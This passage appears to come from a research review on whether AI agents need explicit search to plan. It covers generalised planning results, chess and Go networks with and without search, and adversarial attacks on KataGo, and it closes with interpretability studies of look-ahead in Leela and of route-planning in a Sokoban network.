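If rules of width k are enough, and pursuing their subgoals in order never lengthens the plan, the search takes time proportional to at most N^(k+1), where N is the number of possible facts, ignoring some smaller factors. This bound holds because each call to the search consists of one subgoal and up to k conditions to preserve, so there are only about N^(k+1) different calls, and the program can store the answer to each. With 50 blocks there are 2,601 possible facts, so width 1 gives about 6.8 million calls, compared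 with more than 10^64 possible arrangements of the blocks.

Mao and colleagues then turn the search into a relational network. Such a network stores a list of numbers for each object or group of objects and updates every list with the same learned functions, so it can run on 50 blocks after training on ten. Its depth is the number of layers, and its breadth is the size of the largest group it represents.

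In the general construction, the layers carry out the search step by step. The network's depth grows with the length of the plan, and its breadth is (k + 1) × β, where β is the largest number of objects in any one relation. For Blocks World, the breadth is 4. The network produces its output in one pass, but it isn't strictly reactive because it searches internally.

A smaller network is possible if a simple test of the current state always identifies the right rule. The network then follows one line of subgoals without comparing alternatives. If each subgoal leads to two more that need work, a plan of 1,000 steps needs only about ten levels of subgoals. The saving disappears when the subgoals form a chain, as when the agent has to uncover a block beneath 20 others.

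For goals that consist of a single fact, Mao and colleagues' analysis puts six standard domains into three classes:

- **Constant breadth and depth:** Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. It can go directly from any room to any other, so it never has to find a route.
- **Constant breadth, but depth that grows with the number of objects:** Blocks World, Logistics, Rover and Elevator.
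- **Growing breadth and depth:** Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse and cannot pull them.

The classification depends partly on how the system describes the state, as the size of a plan did in the "fruitcake" problem. If the input lists every block above a given block, not only the one directly on it, one rule can find the top block of any stack, and the chain of subgoals is unnecessary.

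Mao and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks through trial and error on problems with at most ten objects. In the assembly task, the agent had to pick three matching parts in order. In the route task, it had to find a way through a network of cities.

| Task | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 1 | 20% solved | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
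| Route | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Route | 3, 7 or 11, depending on size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncovering a block | 3 | 100%, in 2.9 moves | 100%, in 10.2 moves | 100%, in 15.7 moves |
| Uncovering a block | 4, 6 or 8, depending on size | 100%, in 2.5 moves | 100%, in 3.1 moves | 100%, in 3.5 moves |

The route results show that a policy can fail on larger problems just because it has too few layers. In the block task, the shallow network always succeeded because putting uncovered blocks on the table at random eventually works. But with 50 blocks, it used more than four times as many moves.

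Sokoban is harder because the boxes compete for space. If several boxes block the way, no simple rule gives the order in which to move them, and a box pushed into a corner stays there. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same is true of general task-and-motion planning, in which a robot must choose both what to do with objects and how to move its body. Objects can get in each other's way here too, and the robot has infinitely many possible grasps and paths. Mao and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size probably can't solve either problem in general.

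### Policies learned on small problems

These constructions show that small policies exist, but not that training on small problems will find ones that work on much larger problems. Researchers have trained graph networks, a type of relational network, to find such policies since at least 2021 (*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*). One difficulty is that an agent acting at random on a large problem almost never reaches the goal, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

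In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) let the agent learn from failed runs by replacing the original goal with one it did achieve. An agent that was supposed to stack a on b on c, but stacked d on e on f, has still produced a correct example of building a three-block tower. As the agent improves, it achieves more complex goals by accident, so it learns from progressively harder ones.

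In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) instead use search during training, much as expert iteration does. Their network learns to estimate how many steps remain after each action. At test time, the policy can simply take the action with the lowest estimate.

The test covered ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 90 problems in each. The largest Blocks World problem in training had 29 blocks, and the largest in the test had 488. The table shows the share of problems solved. LAMA is a conventional planner that searches for a plan for each problem from scratch.

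| Domain | Trained policy, no search | Same network with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Spanner (collecting tools on a one-way path) | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Ferry (carrying cars by boat) | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite (taking images from orbit) | 61% | 33% | 100% |
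| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

On average, the policy without search did about as well as LAMA. Adding search made it worse in eight of the ten domains. The search had a limit of 10,000 expansions or one hour per problem, and some problems have a huge number of possible actions at every step. Search also requires comparing distant states, and the network was worse at this than at ranking the actions available in one state. These results are strong evidence against the claim that long, new tasks always require search when acting. They also support amortised planning, since the policy learned from searches on much smaller problems.

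Search helped in the two domains that are most like puzzles, and it helped even more on small puzzles where it had time to run. On 10-by-10 Sokoban boards with four boxes, the policy solved 681 of 1,000 puzzles alone and all 1,000 with search. In PushWorld, a similar game with oddly shaped objects, it solved 93 of 200 puzzles alone and all 200 with search. On a harder set of 63, it solved 5 alone and 48 with search. Training can also fail, as it did on the 24-tile sliding puzzle. The method never solved a training example, so the network had no solution to learn from and solved none of the test puzzles.

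All these policies have considerable advantages over a robot in a kitchen. They receive an exact list of objects, relations and available actions, their actions have predictable effects, and each domain has its own network.

### What graph networks cannot distinguish

Some of the failures come from the type of network. A graph network updates its description of each object using the descriptions of related objects. If two objects have the same kinds of neighbours, whose neighbours also match, and so on, the network gives them the same description. For example, it can't distinguish a ring of six identical objects from two rings of three, because in both cases every object has two identical neighbours.

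Logicians describe this limit as C2, a language that can count objects but use only two variables. It can express "this block is on another block", but not "these three objects are all connected to each other." Satellite and Rovers need distinctions that C2 can't express, and Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner attribute their policy's poor results there to this. Some networks can make these distinctions, but they need more data and are harder to train.

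A short lookahead can also help. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combines a network with a simplified version of IW(1). At each decision, the program explores a limited set of nearby states, the network scores them all, and the agent goes to the best one without backtracking. The exploration handles details that the network would otherwise have to represent.

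This policy solved 98% of the Satellite problems and 74% of the Rovers problems, compared with 57% and 30% for a policy that chose one action at a time. Across all ten domains, the lookahead policy solved 74%, the one without lookahead 58% and LAMA 65%. The learned policies' figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of five tested versions of each. The lookahead is a form of search, but the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of objects.

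The remaining failures have different causes, and only those in Sokoban are good evidence that a task needs extended search. The lookahead policy still solved only 14% of Sokoban problems, which its developers attribute to the difficulty of the domain itself. The policy solved no Floortile problems, apparently because failed runs there rarely contain anything useful for learning. The hardest Childsnack problem starts with 46,703,541 possible actions, and listing the actions on problems of this size can take up to ten minutes.

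### Adequate plans and best plans

A plan is adequate if it reaches the goal within the limits that matter, and finding one can be much easier than finding the best plan. Helmert (2001) studied both tasks across the transport problems used in planning competitions. Mao and colleagues note that in Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator, an agent with several goals can achieve them one at a time, though the resulting plan is usually not the shortest. Learned policies also tend to take extra steps. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner's policy and LAMA both solved every problem in Miconic, but the policy's plans averaged 490 steps and LAMA's 301.

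Everyday tasks usually require only an adequate plan. Someone who clears a table in 14 trips instead of 12 has still cleared it. A company that plans thousands of deliveries a day has more reason to look for shorter routes, but it may also accept routes slightly longer than the shortest.

Tight limits can remove the difference, as they did for the coin-collecting robot with only enough fuel for the shortest route. Irreversible mistakes can make it hard to reach the goal at all, as in Sokoban. The case for reactive policies is therefore strongest when the agent has time and space to spare and can undo its mistakes.

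Nobody in this debate has measured how common such tasks are. Slaney and Thiébaux say that Blocks World has "little direct practical significance", and the organisers of the 2023 competition designed its problems to strain planners. A more informative study would take a representative sample of real tasks, such as a year of warehouse orders or requests to household robots. Researchers could train a policy on the smaller tasks and test it on the larger ones, with and without search, using the same total computation. They would also need to record how close each plan came to the best known plan, how much slack the task allowed and how often a mistake was irreversible.

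If a network of fixed size kept succeeding as the tasks grew, search would be unnecessary for those tasks. The results would favour search if the policy needed an ever larger network while a modest search kept working. Repeating the study with several types of network would help to separate the difficulty of the tasks from the limits of a particular design.

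## Chess and Go as tests of policies without search

Chess allows part of this comparison, because researchers have measured how well networks of different sizes play with and without search. It also has far too many positions for a network to store. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a network could learn from examples.

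### Learning from a search program

Ruoss and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million games on Lichess, an online chess site. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

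They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is a very small search that compares moves one step ahead without working out the opponent's replies. The network has to predict directly what Stockfish found by examining many continuations.

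The test included 10,000 puzzles, and a network got credit for a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution. A network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles, one with 136 million solved 94.5%, and one with 270 million solved 95.4%. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, accuracy on a subset of the puzzles rose from 40.5% with four layers to 81.3% with 16, but did not improve further with 32.

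Memorisation can't explain these results. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data. Even if the largest network had memorised all 133 of those puzzles, it would still have solved 95.3% of the others. The overlap was higher, at 14.7%, for positions from a separate set of ordinary games, mostly because players repeat popular openings.

The network's playing strength is harder to judge because its rating depends on its opponents. The largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% of the points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups play each other too rarely for their ratings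 to be comparable.

They describe a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, don't call any of these networks grandmasters, because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The only result they found outside online play and computer tournaments was for a different network, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0.

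The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Several moves could have a predicted winning chance close to 100%, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. To reduce this problem, Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish whenever the program scored its five best moves above 99%. If Stockfish agreed that all five were above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. Stockfish uses search, so the program's results depend slightly on search.

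### What search adds to the same network

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Both have a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win. The table shows how each program played when it took the policy network's first choice, when it used the value network to compare positions one move ahead, and when it ran a tree search of 400 simulations.

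| Program | How it chose moves | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Comparison one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Comparison one move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, enough to score about 96% against its own policy network. It also cut the number of unsolved puzzles from 1,140 to 40. Comparing positions one move ahead accounted for 126 of the 566 points, so most of the gain came from looking further ahead.

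The search also used several hundred times as much computation per move, which could have gone into a larger network instead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compared networks of 6 million and 240 million parameters, both choosing moves in a single pass. The larger one used about 60 times as much computation, was rated 2347 rather than 2105, and solved 93.5% of the puzzles rather than 65.3%. It gained roughly 136 rating points for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with about 218 for Leela's search. This comparison favours search, but it is crude because the networks differ and a larger network also takes more computation to train.

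A better design can achieve more than either. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that reached a rating of 2374 in a single pass. It outperformed the 270-million-parameter network, which reached 2299, and used less than 2% as much computation per move. The older network receives the board as a line of characters, which puts opposite corners as far apart as possible, although a bishop can move between them in one turn. The newer one treats each square as a unit and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. A weak result from one network is therefore poor evidence of what policies without search can achieve.

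The strongest chess programs all still search, including Leela with the new design. Leela gained more than 100 points when it searched with the new network instead of an older one of similar size, and versions with the new design beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, on a scale that isn't comparable with the Lichess ratings.

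Among weaker programs, a good policy without search can beat a poorer one with search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a model called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search, while its time per move rose from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Two models that chose moves in a single pass still outplayed ChessLFM with search by about 50 to 70 points.

### Training a policy to play without search

Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a search tried each move, as in expert iteration. Miłosz and colleagues point out two problems with using such a network without search. The move that a search tries most often isn't always the best one for a player that cannot search afterwards. The training games also come from a stronger player that searches, so their positions differ from those the network reaches on its own.

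They therefore trained the released Leela network further by letting it play against itself, choosing every move in a single pass and learning from the results. This kind of training can make a policy settle on a few moves and stop trying the others. To prevent this, they added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

Σ p_old(a) × ln( p_old(a) / p_new(a) ).

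Here p_old(a) and p_new(a) are the probabilities that the original and new networks give to move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves. If the original network gave a move 30% and the new one gives it 0.3%, that move contributes 0.3 × ln(100), or about 1.4. A move that the original network gave almost no probability contributes almost nothing. Without any such restraint, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four moves of the game, two by each player.

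After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. On puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves, it rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength rose by only 12 to 17 points, depending on the version, with a margin of error of about eight.

The original network's accuracy falls as the checkmate gets further away. After the correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the mate-in-four puzzles, dividing the mate-in-five success rate by the mate-in-four success rate estimates how often the network finds the first move of a mate in five.

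| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The decline is partly due to longer puzzles offering more chances to make a mistake, but the first move also becomes harder to find when its benefit is further away. This is evidence that a long horizon makes a task harder even for a policy that sees the whole state.

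In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the correct move was its second choice, so a program that could reliably compare the network's top two moves would fix most of these errors with very little search. Further training corrected about 41% of the mistakes where the network had given the right move a probability above 30%, and none where that probability was below 5%.

Skill at puzzles also differed from skill at chess. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any other version, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute the weaker play to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Puzzle scores alone are therefore not enough to establish that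 a policy can carry out a long task.

### Why "interpolation" explains little

People sometimes explain results like these by saying that a network interpolates, or fills in the gaps between its training examples, and that it would fail if it had to extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a precise definition. A new example counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, which means that it is a weighted average of them:

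x = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With one measurement per example, the convex hull is everything between the smallest and largest training values. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 measurements, a new example almost never falls inside.

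According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), the reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a circle's area but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. Most points are therefore near the edge, where few combinations of other points surround them.

The result is even stronger for chess. One can describe the pieces on a board with 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, with a 1 if the piece is there and a 0 if it isn't. A weighted average of boards can have a 0 in some entry only if every board that contributes to it has a 0 there, and the same is true of a 1. So if the average is itself a board, every contributing board must be identical to it. A new arrangement of pieces is therefore never an average of training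 positions, and by this definition it always requires extrapolation, even if it differs from a training position by a single pawn.

Whether test examples lie inside the convex hull of the training examples also depends on whether one considers the raw inputs or the network's internal activity. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test examples did lie inside the hull when measured by activity in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull.

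A more informative test measures how accuracy changes as positions become less familiar. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data every position with three queens, two bishops on squares of the same colour, or other sets of pieces that arise only when a pawn is promoted. The network solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles from the excluded group. The difference was larger in positions from normal games, where the network matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time in familiar positions and about 31% in excluded ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's.

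Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. Against opponents on Lichess, it did about equally well at both. They attribute this to Stockfish searching the same way from any starting position, whereas people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If so, search has an advantage in unfamiliar situations, although this network was a fairly weak player to begin with.

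The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It won 107 of 500 games and finished last. A search program can work towards a new goal once a programmer changes its test for winning. The network had no input for a goal, so it could apply only what it had learned from ordinary chess.

### Opponents trained to find the gaps

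A policy can perform well on average and still play some positions very badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such positions in Go, a game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. They trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which combines a neural network with tree search. They did not train the opponent to play well in general.

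The first opponent tricked KataGo's network into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, but one version of it won only 15% when KataGo used eight visits (traversals of its search tree) per move. A rule against harmful passes stopped the attack completely.

A second opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and about 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changed its prediction only one move before the capture. The same opponent loses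 to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo bot.

One likely reason search helped so little is that KataGo uses its network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, most of the extra visits go to moves elsewhere on the board. The Ms. Pac-Man agents had a similar problem when they searched in new mazes with a network that generalised poorly.

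Training helped more against that particular attack. KataGo's developers started some of its training games from positions with rings. After several months, a new version playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the attacker started winning again after researchers trained it further against the new version.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: the developers' practice positions, nine rounds of training against increasingly strong attackers, and a different type of network. New attacks beat all three. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research group FAR.AI.

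| KataGo version | Attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Adapted ring attack | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023, with more of this training | Newer ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| Trained through nine rounds of attack | "Atari" attack, with many stones one move from capture | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

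More search always helped, but how much it helped varied widely between attacks. It almost eliminated the atari attack and weakened a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Some ring attacks still worked well against a long search. At 65,536 visits, one beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, and another beat the program with the different type of network in 78%.

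A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift and atari attacks do their damage too many moves later for the network to anticipate. Search is a natural remedy because it follows the moves one by one. The rings seem to involve a more basic error in judging which stones are safe, and a search that relies on the same judgement can repeat that error. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never have to defend a ring.

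Most tasks have no opponent training for months to find a policy's mistakes, so these win rates provide little evidence about how often such failures occur in ordinary use. But the failures may also go undiscovered in ordinary use. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

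## Whether networks that answer in one pass look ahead

Leela's policy network solves most chess puzzles without a tree search, but a network with many layers could carry out a small search within a single pass. If Leela finds its moves this way, its success supports the argument for search rather than counting against it. Researchers can't tell from puzzle scores whether it does, so they have examined what happens inside such networks.

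Looking ahead can mean three things. A network might represent a future move, meaning that its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) contain information about that move. It might work out later moves in a sequence from the results of earlier ones. Or it might compare several sequences and choose the action that leads to the best result, which is the only one of the three that counts as search in the narrow sense.

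### Probing and activation patching

A probe is a small model that reads a particular quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind gives each possible answer k a score,

score(k) = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wn × hn,

where h1 to hn are the activations and w1 to wn are weights that the probe has learned for that answer. Its prediction is the answer with the highest score. A probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check for this, researchers train other probes on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random parameters, and compare the results.

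A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on a chess position and on a slightly altered version of it, then repeat the first run with the activations in one place replaced by those from the second. If the output changes a lot, the network was relying on the original activations there. A common measure is the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 13%.

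### Future moves in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to Leela's policy network. This network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at each one.

From 900,000 puzzles, the study kept the roughly 22,500 (2.5%) that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. Sacrifices are unusually common among them. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square.

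Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. They altered each position in a way that changed Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network, which makes it less likely that obvious features explain the results. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

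One connection in the network often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting that one number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

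This is strong evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the first one. There is also some evidence that it extends the line. Parts of the network follow how particular pieces move, such as knights or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the parts that follow the type of piece played on the third move from carrying information away from that piece's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Leela had apparently used the consequences of that move. They did not test whether it compares lines, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

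*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. The connection that links the third move to the first also links the fifth to the first when the moves follow a similar pattern, so Leela seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths.

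Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about 50%. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely, so both lines affect the decision. However, Leela's output stage converts scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability. The scores could come from working out where each line leads or from recognising two familiar patterns. Cruz says the experiments can't determine which.

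### Winning moves that later layers reject

Leela can also find a winning line and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output.

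They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles with the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela's final answer had to be wrong. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves were on the board, so it could have finished the line. Patching produced a similar pattern to that in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

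About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the later layers tend to favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that Leela had previously solved.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Comparing those two positions would therefore have corrected most of the mistakes, which suggests that the policy doesn't reliably make such comparisons internally. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that Leela uses in training, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so explicit search usually corrected mistakes that the network's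 internal look-ahead had not prevented.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence from Sokoban is more detailed. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network by trial and error on 10-by-10 puzzles with four boxes, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The best-known version has three layers and runs them three times before each action. It keeps its activations from one step to the next, so it can spread a computation over several steps.

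The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. On harder levels, making the agent wait a few steps before its first action increased the share solved by about five percentage points, but waiting did not help a simpler recurrent network. On the hardest levels, an explicit tree search guided by a small network still solved more (94% in ten hours) than a larger network alone (80% in less than 48 minutes).

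Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether extra time improves the result. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. Including such a network makes sense when assessing how capable it is, but its success could come from amortised planning, so it wouldn't show that the network searches when it acts.

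Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. For each square, one of their probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before acting.

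Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They made 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 in which the agent walked to the boxes and 200 in which it pushed a box. The agent normally took the short route. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or box down the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Edits of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The plans therefore influence what the agent does over many steps.

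*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps first removed about 75% of these circles, so the agent apparently circles to give the network time to finish its plan.

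They looked for signs of search among several plans and found none. Probes didn't find a stored value for each plan, and extra time didn't help more on levels where a standard search program had to examine more states. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan rather than generating several and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism. The network has sets of activations, which they call path channels, that cover the whole board. Each of the main ones stands for movement in one direction. A high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. The network builds a route as follows:

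1. It marks possible movements on squares near the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends the routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, a few squares at a time. It prefers to continue straight and turns when it can't.
3. It puts negative values at obstacles. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

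Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. When the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

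The last step of the mechanism is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a network comparing options. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and then the slightly stronger one eliminated the other. Removing the connections between them left both active. But the strength of a route doesn't measure how much reward it would bring. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

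Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser. That seems reasonable, because the network generates possible routes, rejects blocked ones and selects one of the rest. Its search is still much more limited than a chess program's.

### Networks made of many local rules

Other networks seem to get their results from large collections of simple rules. Some networks trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players capture discs by surrounding them in a line, learn to keep track of the board. In 2024, interpretability researchers reported that one of these networks relied on many separate rules, each applying to a small part of the board, rather than on a general procedure for flipping discs.

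Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar finding by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that networks can do arithmetic with a set of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. To add 47 and 36, for example, one rule might favour answers in the eighties and another answers ending in 3. Together the rules single out 83, although neither computes the sum.

Leela could be using rules of this kind that span several moves. In a smothered mate, a player sacrifices the queen next to a cornered king, a rook has to capture it, and a knight then gives checkmate because the king's own pieces block its escape. A network that has trained on thousands of these could recognise the arrangement and play the queen move immediately. It would have to check whether the knight can reach the square from which it gives checkmate. A probe could then read the knight's move from that square's activations, and patching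 those activations would make the network miss the sacrifice, even if the network never worked out what happens after the queen move.

Cruz found that Leela uses the same connection at several depths, which makes it less likely that Leela has a separate rule for every line. Leela could still be using a set of patterns that apply at different depths.

### Testing whether a network compares lines

The chess studies give strong evidence that Leela represents later moves, some evidence that it extends a line of play, and only weak evidence that it compares lines by their results. The Sokoban studies show that a network can represent routes, extend them, and choose between two of them. Neither set shows a network ranking many complete plans by their outcomes.

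A modified version of Sokoban could test this more directly. Researchers could make some targets worth more than others, so the shortest route isn't always the best. They would keep certain combinations of layouts and values out of the training levels and look for the activations that represent each target's value. In new levels with two open routes of equal length, they could gradually lower the represented value of one target without changing the board.

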